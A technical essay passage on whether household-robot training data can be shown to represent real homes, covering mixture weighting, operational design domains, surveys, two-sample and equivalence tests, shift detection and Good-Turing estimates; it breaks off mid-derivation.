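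Users' requests are hard to predict when a robot accepts instructions in words. The instruction is one of the inputs to the robot's policy, and the user chooses it, whereas a dishwasher limits the user to a few buttons. Each new skill also widens the range of requests the robot can attempt, so the maker's list of intended tasks becomes a poorer guide to what customers will ask for.

### Danger between ordinary objects

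The main example in the Berkeley paper is a request to move a desk lamp. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware many times, but this time the lamp's cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot can plan a path on which its arm hits nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor when it lifts the lamp. Tsai and colleagues conclude that recognizing familiar objects and checking for direct collisions do not show that the pitcher is safe.

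The scene is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness in the coverage measures used to check data against a written description. Training data that included the lamp and the pitcher together would count as covering the pair, even if the cord lay flat on the table every time. To capture the danger, the description would need an entry for cords that pass through handles. A kitchen with 100 loose objects has 4,950 pairs, and the objects in each pair can rest on, hang from, lean against or tangle with each other. Almost all of these arrangements are harmless. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues mention a blanket left on a space heater and bleach mixed with ammonia as exceptions, and consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

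Tsai and colleagues review an experiment that suggests interpretation is the weak point. It tested a safeguard called CORE, which uses camera images to work out where a robot should not go, then keeps it out. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place. When the boundary was correct, CORE enforced it without fail. For the lamp, Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the request and the positions of both objects fixed and changing only the route of the cord. This would show whether the robot notices the connection, but such tests can only cover connections that somebody has already thought of.

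### Why there is no universal distribution of homes

Suppose that a maker somehow had a perfect description of every home. It would still have to decide how much each home should count. Let $P(x \mid h)$ be the distribution of situations $x$ in home $h$, and let $w(h)$ be that home's share of the robot's total use. The overall distribution is a weighted mixture:

$$P(x) = \sum_h w(h)\,P(x \mid h), \qquad \sum_h w(h) = 1 .$$

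*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets for studying distribution shift, describes data as a mixture of "domains", such as hospitals or wildlife cameras, that have different weights in training and testing. In some of the data sets the test domains are entirely new, while in others only their proportions change. A home robot faces both problems, since a customer's home is almost always new to it and the mix of customers changes over time.

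The weight of each type of home in a robot's overall success rate depends on who buys the robot and how often they run it. Suppose it succeeds in 98% of runs in detached houses and 70% of runs in small flats. If four-fifths of all runs take place in houses, its overall success rate is 92.4%. If the price then falls and more people in flats buy one, flats may come to account for half of all runs. The overall rate would drop to 84%, although neither the robot nor any home had changed.

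There is no universal distribution of homes for the data to match. Calling data "representative of homes" means little until someone specifies whose homes, and whether each household, each hour of use or each run counts equally. A maker can choose a definition, for instance by weighting its test homes to match one country's housing. This gives auditors a definite target, which is much better than leaving the weights unstated. But the target describes a population of homes, while each robot meets only the conditions in its own home $h$, distributed as $P(x \mid h)$.

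An average success rate can hide differences between homes. An average of 90% across 100 equally weighted homes could mean that the robot succeeds in nine runs out of ten in every home. A family whose robot failed could then tell it to try again, and if the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 99.9% of the time. But the same average could mean that the robot always succeeds in 90 homes and always fails in the other 10, where trying again would not help. In that case, a tester who made 1,000 runs in one randomly chosen home would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

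When a model has seen the domains in training but their proportions may change, Koh and colleagues usually judge it by its worst domain. In one of their examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% from Africa. The worst case is less practical for home robots, because any robot will fail completely in some home. It would be more useful to report the share of test homes in which the robot reached a stated success rate.

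Different places do not always produce different results. Koh and colleagues also examined images taken from cars in different locations and found no appreciable drop in object recognition. The mixture argument shows that a maker cannot assume the same of homes and has to check results home by home.

### Warehouses, roads and the case for a narrower domain

Warehouses and roads are not fully predictable either. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a report on a panel at an automotive engineering congress, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note that warehouses can contain moving people, shifting stock and unexpected obstructions. They also consider it infeasible to list in advance every scenario a vehicle or robot might meet in a changing environment.

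Warehouse operators, robotaxi companies and hospitals have more control over a robot's working conditions than households do. A warehouse manager can mark out lanes, standardize the shelves, train the staff and keep children and dogs out. A robotaxi company can choose its streets, map them beforehand and suspend the service in heavy snow. Hospitals have some of the same powers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could physically get through a crowded corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. The safety guarantees lapse if the robot leaves its permitted domain, so somebody has to keep it there, and in a private home that job falls to the customer.

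The maker of a home robot may reply that it can narrow its domain too. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the operational design domain (ODD) as a success for automated vehicles and recommends extending it to AI systems in general. There are at least four ways to narrow the kitchen robot's domain.

| Restriction | What becomes easier to describe | What remains | What the customer loses |
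|---|---|---|---|
| One task, such as loading the dishwasher | the requests | dishes of every shape, people, pets | every other chore |
| One room | the layout and furniture | all the differences between kitchens | help with cups left in the living room |
| Low speed | the consequences of a collision | snagged cords, misplaced objects | time |
| A mapping visit before first use | stairs, counter heights, floors | everything that moves | money, privacy and quick set-up |

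Restricting the robot to one skill would limit its usefulness the most. Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, asked people what they would want a home robot to do with household devices. If the robot had to operate every device by hand, 96.0% of the requests would need more than one skill, and 59.8% would need at least four. The researchers had told participants to imagine a versatile robot, so these figures may overstate what buyers of a simpler one would expect.

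Moving slowly gives the robot more time to react and makes collisions gentler, but a cord pulled slowly can still tip over a pitcher. Slow movement also makes the robot tedious to use. In the simulated home that Pyo and colleagues built, a human operator took 130.5 seconds per task on average. At a quarter of that speed, the average task would take nearly nine minutes.

A mapping visit is the most direct way to address the mixture problem, because it replaces a guess about homes in general with measurements of the customer's own home. This works well in a hospital. In a home, though, much of what the technician records will have moved by the next day, and requiring a visit defeats the purpose of a consumer robot that anybody can set up.

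Robot vacuum cleaners show that narrowing a robot's use can work. They stay on the floor and lift nothing, and these limits are built into their design, which makes them far more dependable than a line in the manual about thick rugs. Even so, a vacuum cleaner can catch a lamp cord. Makers of general-purpose robots have less room to impose such limits, since they are selling the range of things the robot can do. Jae-Seong Lee's objection to humanoids that are safe only in standardized rooms also applies here.

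### What engineers say about specifying data

Narrowing the domain helps only if engineers can turn the narrower domain into data requirements. Interviews suggest that they find this difficult even for cars. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mainly for vehicles and telecommunications. Four said that they lacked guidelines for selecting data and that selection could rest on unwritten habits. Six said that requirements for variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One had been told to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Another wondered how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow, and a third asked, "Is there a good measure of variety?"

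Three of the ten said that an unclear design domain made the training data hard to specify. Heyn and colleagues also list the more awkward problem that the design domain may depend on the data available. If a maker of kitchen robots has recordings only from tiled kitchens and then writes "tiled floors" into its ODD, the data will match the description because of how the maker wrote it, so the match will not be evidence about customers' floors.

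A description can also fall out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about the systems that interpret a car's sensor data. New models, sensors and functions often arrived faster than the companies could revise their written requirements, so the documents no longer matched what the system did. Regional differences added to the work. One engineering manager recalled that only European crash-test standards used to matter, but tests are now being adjusted for each country.

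García and colleagues studied service robotics by interviewing 18 practitioners at 15 companies and collecting 156 survey responses from 26 countries. Of the survey respondents, 83% agreed that making robots robust was a challenge, and 74% agreed that validating them was. Practitioners commonly helped robots adapt to new conditions by testing as many real situations as possible and then programming responses to the problems they found. One interviewee said it was hard to guarantee that a system trained on a data set would learn the right things to be safe in a completely different environment.

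These studies are better at identifying problems than at measuring how common they are. The interview studies used small, deliberately chosen samples, and only 6% of those invited responded to García and colleagues' survey. Their study also predates most of today's learned robot policies. Still, the car engineers had large amounts of driving data and published standards for describing roads. Makers of home robots have less to start from, so they probably find the task harder.

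### Asking households what they want

Makers can also ask the people who will use the robots what they want done. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities. They took activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, and from the titles of WikiHow articles. Then 1,461 people in the United States rated 2,090 activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each activity received 50 ratings, and the averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest and games scored lowest. Most of the objects in the final collection appear in only a few activities, so a robot trained on even a long list of common chores would get little experience with most household objects.

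The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About 75% were white, a higher share than in the US population, and only 5.74% reported a disability. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disabled and elderly people are often expected to benefit most from robots, and suggest surveying them separately.

Before the survey, they had also removed activities that required certain kinds of physics, took more than a day, or depended on taste or smell, because the simulator could not handle them. They excluded every activity involving other people or live animals, so feeding the cat could not make the list even if many respondents wanted it. The survey is good evidence of which solitary chores Americans would like to hand over, but it cannot show how often a home robot will have to work around a child or a dog.

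Pyo and colleagues surveyed 129 participants, who wrote their own requests, and kept 1,443 requests from 108 of them after removing unusable answers. Of these requests, 58.4% involved checking a device or waiting for something to happen, which a benchmark built around moving objects could easily leave out. Participants still had to choose from 18 kinds of device and 124 household objects, so the survey could not cover anything outside those lists.

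The simulator limited this study as well, but at a later stage, so the loss can be measured. Of 871 requests that required both a device and some physical work, the researchers dropped 327, or 38%, because the simulator could not run them. They removed another 148 for other reasons and chose 40 tasks from the remaining 396. Success on all 40 would not show whether a robot could handle the requests that were too difficult to simulate.

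Both surveys are about what people want done. To estimate the weights in the mixture, a maker would also need to know what homes contain and how often each condition occurs. Time-use surveys can help estimate how often people wash dishes, but they do not record how many kitchens have a loose rug or a dim lamp.

### Recording real homes: the case of HIW500

Recordings from real homes avoid the limits of a simulator, but someone still has to choose which homes to record. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) contains more than 500 hours of data from homes in Southeast Asia. Human operators controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid robot as it cleaned up rooms, restocked a fridge, washed clothes and did other chores. The dataset's published list has 11 tasks. BitRobot presents the data as an alternative to data recorded only in laboratories, and notes that layout, lighting, clutter and the state of objects vary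 between recordings.

The number of hours in a data set does not show how many different homes it includes. *Training Household Robots* (Stevens, 2023) describes an earlier collection from New York University and Meta that has 13 hours from 22 homes, or about 35 minutes per home. People did the tasks themselves with a gripper on a stick, which is easier to carry into a stranger's home than a humanoid. In the mixture, more hours in one home give more information about $P(x \mid h)$ for that home, but only additional homes give new values of $h$. Even if the 22 homes were a random sample, there would be about a 10% chance that none of them had a feature found in one home in ten.

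The homes in HIW500 are unlikely to be a random sample. The project chose the region, and each household presumably had to agree to let a team operate a humanoid in its home for many hours. Families with a newborn or a nervous dog may be less willing to take part. The robot also needed enough room to walk and turn, which tends to exclude very small or crowded homes. The choice of tasks narrows the sample further.

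How much the location of the recordings matters depends on where the customers live. For a company selling robots in Southeast Asia, the location is an advantage that few other data sets offer, and the company could check how its buyers' homes differ from the recorded ones. A company selling in Norway could still use the recordings to teach a robot to open a fridge or pick up rubbish, but it would need other evidence to claim that the robot's data resemble Norwegian homes.

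## Statistical tests that compare training data with data from real use

The company selling in Norway could get that evidence by recording in some Norwegian homes and comparing the new images with its training images using a two-sample test. The test's null hypothesis is that both sets of images came from the same distribution. The engineer reduces the difference between the sets to one number, then calculates the probability of getting a number at least that large if the hypothesis were true. If this probability, the p-value, is below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the engineer rejects the hypothesis. The test's power is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when the distributions differ.

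Statisticians have had good tests for a single measurement, such as brightness, since the 1930s. An image consists of thousands of measurements, so comparing sets of images requires other methods.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose an engineer scores every image with some function $f$ and compares the average score of the training images with that of the customers' images. If the two distributions are identical, the averages agree whatever the function. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class $F$ can produce between distributions $P$ and $Q$:

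$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\big).$$

The class has to be limited to smooth functions, because a jagged enough function could separate any two finite sets of images.

In practice nobody searches through the functions. The engineer picks a kernel $k(x,y)$, a formula for how similar two images are. A common choice is $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The kernel determines the class of functions, and the squared discrepancy becomes

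$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] .$$

The first term is the average similarity of two independent training images, $x$ and $x'$. The second is the average similarity of two images from customers, $y$ and $y'$. The third is twice the average similarity of a training image and a customer's image. If both sets come from the same distribution, pairs with one image from each set are as similar on average as pairs from the same set, so the three terms cancel.

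Suppose a crude kernel $k$ equals 1 if two kitchens have the same type of floor and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 80% of kitchens have tile and 20% have carpet, while customers' kitchens are split evenly. Two randomly chosen training kitchens match with probability 0.68, two customers' kitchens with probability 0.5, and one kitchen from each group with probability 0.5. The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

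With $m$ training images and $n$ customers' images, the engineer replaces each expectation by an average over pairs and leaves out pairs of an image with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{mn} .$$

This estimate is correct on average, though it can be slightly negative. To get a p-value, the engineer pools the images, splits them at random into two new sets, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an estimate at least as large as the original. The method remains popular, and *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the same definition and estimate.

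With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal, so a test with enough data will eventually detect any difference. But nobody can say in advance how much data is enough, as Gretton and colleagues prove with a construction that applies to every two-sample test. For example, the "real world" could consist of only 10,000 images drawn from the training distribution, each equally likely to appear. A tester who draws 100 images from it has about a 61% chance of drawing no image twice. (The paper gives 63% as a lower limit, but the exact value is slightly smaller.) If no image repeats, the sample looks exactly like 100 fresh images from the training distribution, so no test can tell them apart. To guarantee detection at a fixed sample size, an engineer must make some assumption about the kind of difference to expect.

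### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes another method, which tests whether a classifier can tell the two sets of data apart. The engineer takes equal numbers of training images and customers' images, labels each with its origin, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. The engineer then trains a classifier on one part to predict an image's origin and measures its accuracy on the other. If the distributions are the same, the classifier has no real difference to learn, so its accuracy should stay near 50%.

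Under the null hypothesis, accuracy on $n$ held-out images is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. For 400 images, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy would exceed the mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level is 50 + 1.645 × 2.5 = 54.1%. A classifier must therefore get at least 217 of the 400 images right.

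The result is easier to interpret than an MMD because an engineer can look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to customers and see what is new about their homes. The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the difference between the two distributions. The best possible classifier is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 D$, where $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A true accuracy of 60% therefore means that $D$ is at least 0.2. It doesn't give an upper bound, because a better classifier might be more accurate.

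The calculation requires 400 independent images, but Abrecht and colleagues consider even approximately independent samples very hard to obtain for data as complex as a car's sensor readings. If frames of the same kitchen appear in both the classifier's training and test sets, the classifier can memorize which group of homes each kitchen belongs to and score close to 100%, even when both groups come from the same population. Splitting the data by home prevents this, but 400 independent images may then require 400 homes.

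### Tests on image features

Both methods work poorly on raw pixels when images are scarce. Kernel tests lose power as the number of measurements per image grows, and two pictures of the same kitchen can differ in nearly every pixel because the camera moved. Engineers therefore usually convert each image into a short list of numbers, called features, and compare those.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early systematic comparison of feature choices on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They altered the test images in known ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. The table gives selected results, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

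| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, by MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Features from an untrained network, by MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Class probabilities from an image classifier, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Origin guessed by a purpose-trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

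The best method overall took the existing classifier for the main task and compared the probabilities it gave to each class on the two sets of data. The classifier trained specifically for the test did badly with few images because it had to use half of them for training. With 100 images, even the best method detected only 14% of the small shifts, compared with 82% of the large ones.

A test that compares features can miss a difference between two sets of images, because different images can have the same features. A network trained to recognize crockery, for example, may give the same output for a mug on a dry counter and a mug on a wet one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but suspect that they are rare when nobody is trying to fool the test. This seems optimistic for a robot, because networks trained to name objects learn to ignore lighting,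 position and background, and a gripper may depend on them.

Features can also differ when the customers' homes are just like the training homes. This can happen when an engineer runs the test on the same images used to train the network. The network tends to be more confident about those images than about new ones, so the two sets of features differ. A fixed conversion from images to features can't cause this by itself, since equal distributions of images give equal distributions of features. Rabanser and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the features on one set of images and running the test on others. A robot maker would likewise need to keep some homes out of the network's training data and use them for the test.

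Later methods learn the kernel from data. Gretton (2023), in the lecture *Kernel Methods for Two-Sample and Goodness-Of-Fit Testing*, poses the problem of distinguishing CIFAR-10 from a similar dataset, CIFAR-10.1, and points to a 2020 method in which a neural network supplies the kernel. Engineers train the network to make the test as powerful as possible, so they do not have to choose features by hand. However, this training also tunes the test to find any difference between the datasets, including differences that do not affect a robot.

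### Why these tests cannot verify a match

Suppose that 4% of customers' images show a toddler, no training image does, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The best possible classifier labels the toddler images as customer images and all others as training images, and is right 52% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a test with 400 held-out images has only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, so the maker would probably get a non-significant result even though the training data contains no toddlers.

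Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the tests then detect differences that may not matter. With 100,000 independent held-out images, a classifier that separates training images from real-use images with only 50.3% accuracy is enough to reject equality, and a slightly different image-compression setting could easily produce that result. Rabanser and colleagues' tests rejected equality between the training and test digits in MNIST, which researchers generally treat as coming from one distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, with a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, but this did not harm the digit classifier. In another experiment, they split photographs of objects by viewing angle, and the tests correctly detected the split although the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

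A p-value depends on both the size of the difference between the datasets and the amount of data, and it does not show whether the difference matters. No two sets of real homes have exactly the same distribution, so a maker with enough images can expect to find a statistically significant difference every time. Data that deliberately include extra examples of rare dangers will also fail the test unless the maker reweights them first.

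To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that look most typical of the new setting and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this worked with labels for only a thousandth to a hundredth of the full sample. Somebody still has to supply the right answers, which for a robot may mean demonstrating the right action.

### Equivalence tests

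An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The engineer first sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the training data and the data from real use. The null hypothesis is that the true difference exceeds this margin, and only strong evidence that the difference is smaller can reject it. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic medicine is absorbed like the original.

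A maker might want to show that the share of kitchens with a loose rug differs by less than ten percentage points between training homes and customers' homes. If 40 of 100 homes in each group have one, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −11 to +11 points. This extends beyond the margin, so the maker can't claim equivalence at the 5% level. With 400 of 1,000 homes in each group, the interval shrinks to about ±3.6 points and the maker can make the claim. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, so a careless reader might take the smaller study as proof of a match.

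The margin should be based on how much a mismatch in the data would change the robot's performance. The kitchen robot succeeds 95% of the time in clear kitchens and 60% of the time in cluttered ones, so a ten-point error in the share of cluttered kitchens changes its overall success rate by 3.5 points. The maker can decide whether that is tolerable before collecting any data.

For many conditions at once, the natural measure is the total variation distance. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of condition $i$ in training and in use, and $a_i$ the robot's success rate in that condition. If $a_i$ is the same in both places, then

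$$\Big|\sum_i p_i a_i - \sum_i q_i a_i\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance. If a maker could show that it was below 0.05, the overall success rates could differ by at most five percentage points, whatever the individual success rates were. The maker could then certify that the data were representative, which isn't possible with an ordinary two-sample test.

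### How many samples it takes to certify closeness

Such a certificate needs a lot of data when the list of conditions is long. *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2017) gives an example that shows why. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds of kitchen and two teams each visit 1,000 kitchens at random, each team sees at most a tenth of the kinds, and only about 1% of all the kinds turn up in both samples. Comparing the two lists directly would wrongly suggest that the samples came from different distributions.

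Exact equality is easier to test because matches between sampled kitchens provide evidence even when most kinds of kitchen are missing from the samples. If the distributions are equal, two kitchens from different teams are as likely to match as two from the same team. MMD with the floor kernel makes the same comparison.

*Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) gives the number of samples needed to tell whether two distributions over $k$ categories are equal or at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The distance is $\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, twice the total variation distance. Up to a constant factor, the number of samples is the larger of $k^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ and $k^{1/2}/\varepsilon^2$.

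To certify closeness, a test must accept distributions that are slightly different, at most $\varepsilon_1$ apart, and still reject those at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that this takes at least on the order of

$$\max\!\left\{\frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon_2^2},\,\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon_2^{4/3}}\right\} + \frac{k}{\log k}\,\max\!\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},\,\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}\Big)^{2}\right\}$$

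samples. The first part is the cost of testing exact equality. The second is the price of tolerance, which vanishes if $\varepsilon_1$ is zero. If $\varepsilon_1$ is half of $\varepsilon_2$ and both stay fixed as the list grows, the second part dominates and the requirement is of order $k/\log k$. Valiant and Valiant's method of estimating the distance reaches that order, so the limit is tight up to a constant.

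| Number of categories $k$ | Testing equality, $k^{2/3}$ | Certifying closeness, $k/\ln k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 9,765,625 | 46,000 | 607,000 |

These figures leave out the constants and the effect of the distances, so they show how the requirements grow and should not be used as sample sizes. The gap between the two tasks is small for short lists but reaches a factor of 13 in the last row, which is for all combinations of the kitchen robot's ten factors at five levels each. According to *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (2017), when one of the distributions is already known, the squared error of the best estimate from $n$ samples is of order $k/(n \ln n)$, so halving the error takes nearly four times as many samples.

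Real kitchens are easier to test than the worst case the theorems describe, because a few combinations account for most homes. A maker can also shorten the list by comparing each factor separately, as with the rugs, but this misses differences in how factors combine. Every calculation of this kind still needs a finite list of categories and, like a coverage figure, misses differences within a category.

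### From similar images to similar errors

The inequality for total variation assumed that the robot succeeds equally often in a given condition wherever it works. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound without that assumption, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It applies to a model $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda .$$

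Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the model's error rate on the source, where the training data came from, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the target, where people will use it. Two models of the same type as $h$ may disagree more or less often on target images than on source images. The divergence $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of these models. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total of source and target error that any single model of this type can achieve.

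To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their disagreement rate on the target. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus $\tfrac12 d$. On the source, they disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

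An engineer can measure the source error on held-out training data and estimate the divergence with unlabelled images from customers' homes. A common way to approximate the divergence is to train a classifier to tell the training images from the home images, as in the classifier test. But $\lambda$ includes an error rate on the target, which can't be measured without labelled target data.

The concept shift in the earlier example, where some homes keep pans on hooks and others keep them in drawers, affects only $\lambda$. Suppose that all the training families use hooks, all the customers use drawers, and pans appear in 20% of otherwise similar images in both sets. A model with zero source error then has a target error of 20%, but the divergence is zero, so no comparison of images can detect the problem.

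Engineers often assume that $\lambda$ is small because a competent person could do the task in both places. This assumption is reasonable for recognizing a mug but much less so for tasks that depend on house rules. An engineer with enough labelled examples from customers' homes to estimate $\lambda$ could use them to measure the target error directly and would not need the bound. The bound covers only single decisions, so it leaves out the errors that build up once a policy is controlling the robot. It is also only an upper limit, so a large divergence does not imply a large loss of performance.

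### Comparing the robot's performance instead

The alternative is to test for a change in how well the robot works. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) do this in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, where they call a new setting "out of distribution" only if the robot performs worse there on average than in the training setting. New wallpaper, for example, does not count as a shift if the robot works just as well with it.

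The cost of a run is a number from 0 to 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one, and the robot must be able to measure it afterwards. An "environment" can be a room, an object to grasp or a gust of wind. The $m$ training environments must be independent draws from one distribution, and the $n$ new environments must be independent draws from a second, which may be identical to the first. The method assumes nothing else about the two distributions.

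The engineers need a ceiling on the policy's expected cost in the training setting. They get it from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how far performance on a finite training set can flatter a policy. They choose a probability distribution over policies before seeing the data, adjust it during training, and draw one policy from the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of that policy is no more than

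$$\overline{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D_2 + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{m}/(\delta/2)^3\big)}{2m}} ,$$

where $C_S$ is the average cost in the training environments and $D_2$ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies. The robot then runs in $n$ new environments at an average cost of $C_{S'}$, and the engineers compute

$$\Delta = C_{S'} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \overline{C} .$$

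The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of runs. If $\Delta$ is above zero, the detector reports a harmful shift, and the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta + \delta'$. A second calculation, with a floor in place of the ceiling, lets the detector report that the new setting is no harder than the old one, again with a limit on the error rate. If neither condition holds, the detector reports "unknown". The second calculation works like an equivalence test, since a favourable result requires evidence. It also avoids the $k/\log k$ requirement, because it compares average cost rather than the shares of $k$ conditions.

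Farid and colleagues first trained a simulated robot arm to grasp 500 mugs and obtained a ceiling of 0.1 with $\delta$ = 0.01. (The formula gives at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so they must have rounded the figure or used a tighter version.) They allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector reported a shift after four bowls in simulation and after three with a real arm. It reported no shift for mugs like those in training. They also placed mugs over wider and wider areas. The training area was 10 centimetres across, and the detector reported a shift at 40 centimetres in simulation and 50 with the real arm.

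In the other experiment, a small drone flew between obstacles using a depth image. Farid and colleagues compared their task-driven detector with two established methods, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which look for unusual outputs from the policy's network. In one simulated setting, they reduced the number of obstacles from nine to four, placed at random, which barely changed the drone's average performance. Given ten environments at a time, the established methods raised an alarm in 100% and 98.6% of cases, and the task-driven detector in 0.1%.

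They then flew a real drone ten times in each of several conditions. The detector correctly ignored an easier course, and it reported a shift when a fan blew at full strength, about five metres per second. The depth image does not show wind, so a method that relied on the network's output could not have detected it. On a course with narrower gaps, ten flights were too few for the detector to reach the required confidence.

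It succeeded with so few trials because the shifts were large. With a ceiling of 0.1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, ten runs trigger an alarm only if at least six fail. If the robot's failure rate rose from 10% to 20%, it would take more than 160 runs at the new rate to raise an alarm. Engineers can get fewer "unknown" answers by accepting more false alarms. For safety-critical uses, Farid and colleagues suggest a strict limit on wrongly declaring a setting safe, such as 10%, and a loose limit on false alarms, such as 90%.

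A kitchen robot would fit several of the assumptions poorly. Ten runs in one kitchen are not ten independent environments. The robot may be unable to tell whether it put the cup in the right cupboard, and the cost includes only what the maker decided to count, so it may leave out harms such as frightening a dog. The detector also relies on failures that have already happened, which is acceptable for a dropped mug but not for an injured child. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting costs in advance as future work, and runtime monitors, which check a robot while it operates, serve a similar purpose.

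The ceiling is also a problem for robots built on large general-purpose models, because their makers cannot list the training environments or show that those environments were drawn independently. They could instead test the finished policy in fresh homes and compute a ceiling from the results. With 100 homes and the same $\delta$ of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives a ceiling about 15 percentage points above the measured failure rate.

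Rare failures are still hard to detect. If the robot fails only when a toddler is present, and toddlers are present in 4% of runs, its failure rate rises by at most four percentage points. Even with a perfectly accurate ceiling on that rate, the detector would need about 1,000 independent runs to detect a rise of that size.

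## How much data is enough, and what the unseen remainder implies

However many homes a maker records, its robot will meet situations missing from the recordings. The maker has enough data when those situations are rare enough, or harmless enough, for the robot's intended use. Coverage figures can't settle this, because they include only the conditions somebody has listed. Statisticians can estimate how common the missing situations are without listing them.

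### Estimating the share never seen

Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot films homes and notes the type of each object that appears: mug, mug, colander, mug, garlic press. The missing mass is the probability that the next sighting is of a type not yet on the list. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is

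$$\widehat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of sightings and $\Phi_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once.

We can see why it works by removing one sighting from the data and checking whether its type still appears among the other $n-1$. The type is missing exactly when it appeared only once in the full data. Each such sighting would have been new to someone who had only the other $n-1$, and these sightings make up a share $\Phi_1/n$ of the data.

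The algebra confirms this. A type with probability $p_j$ appears exactly once in $n$ independent sightings with probability $n p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$, and it never appears with probability $(1-p_j)^n$. Therefore

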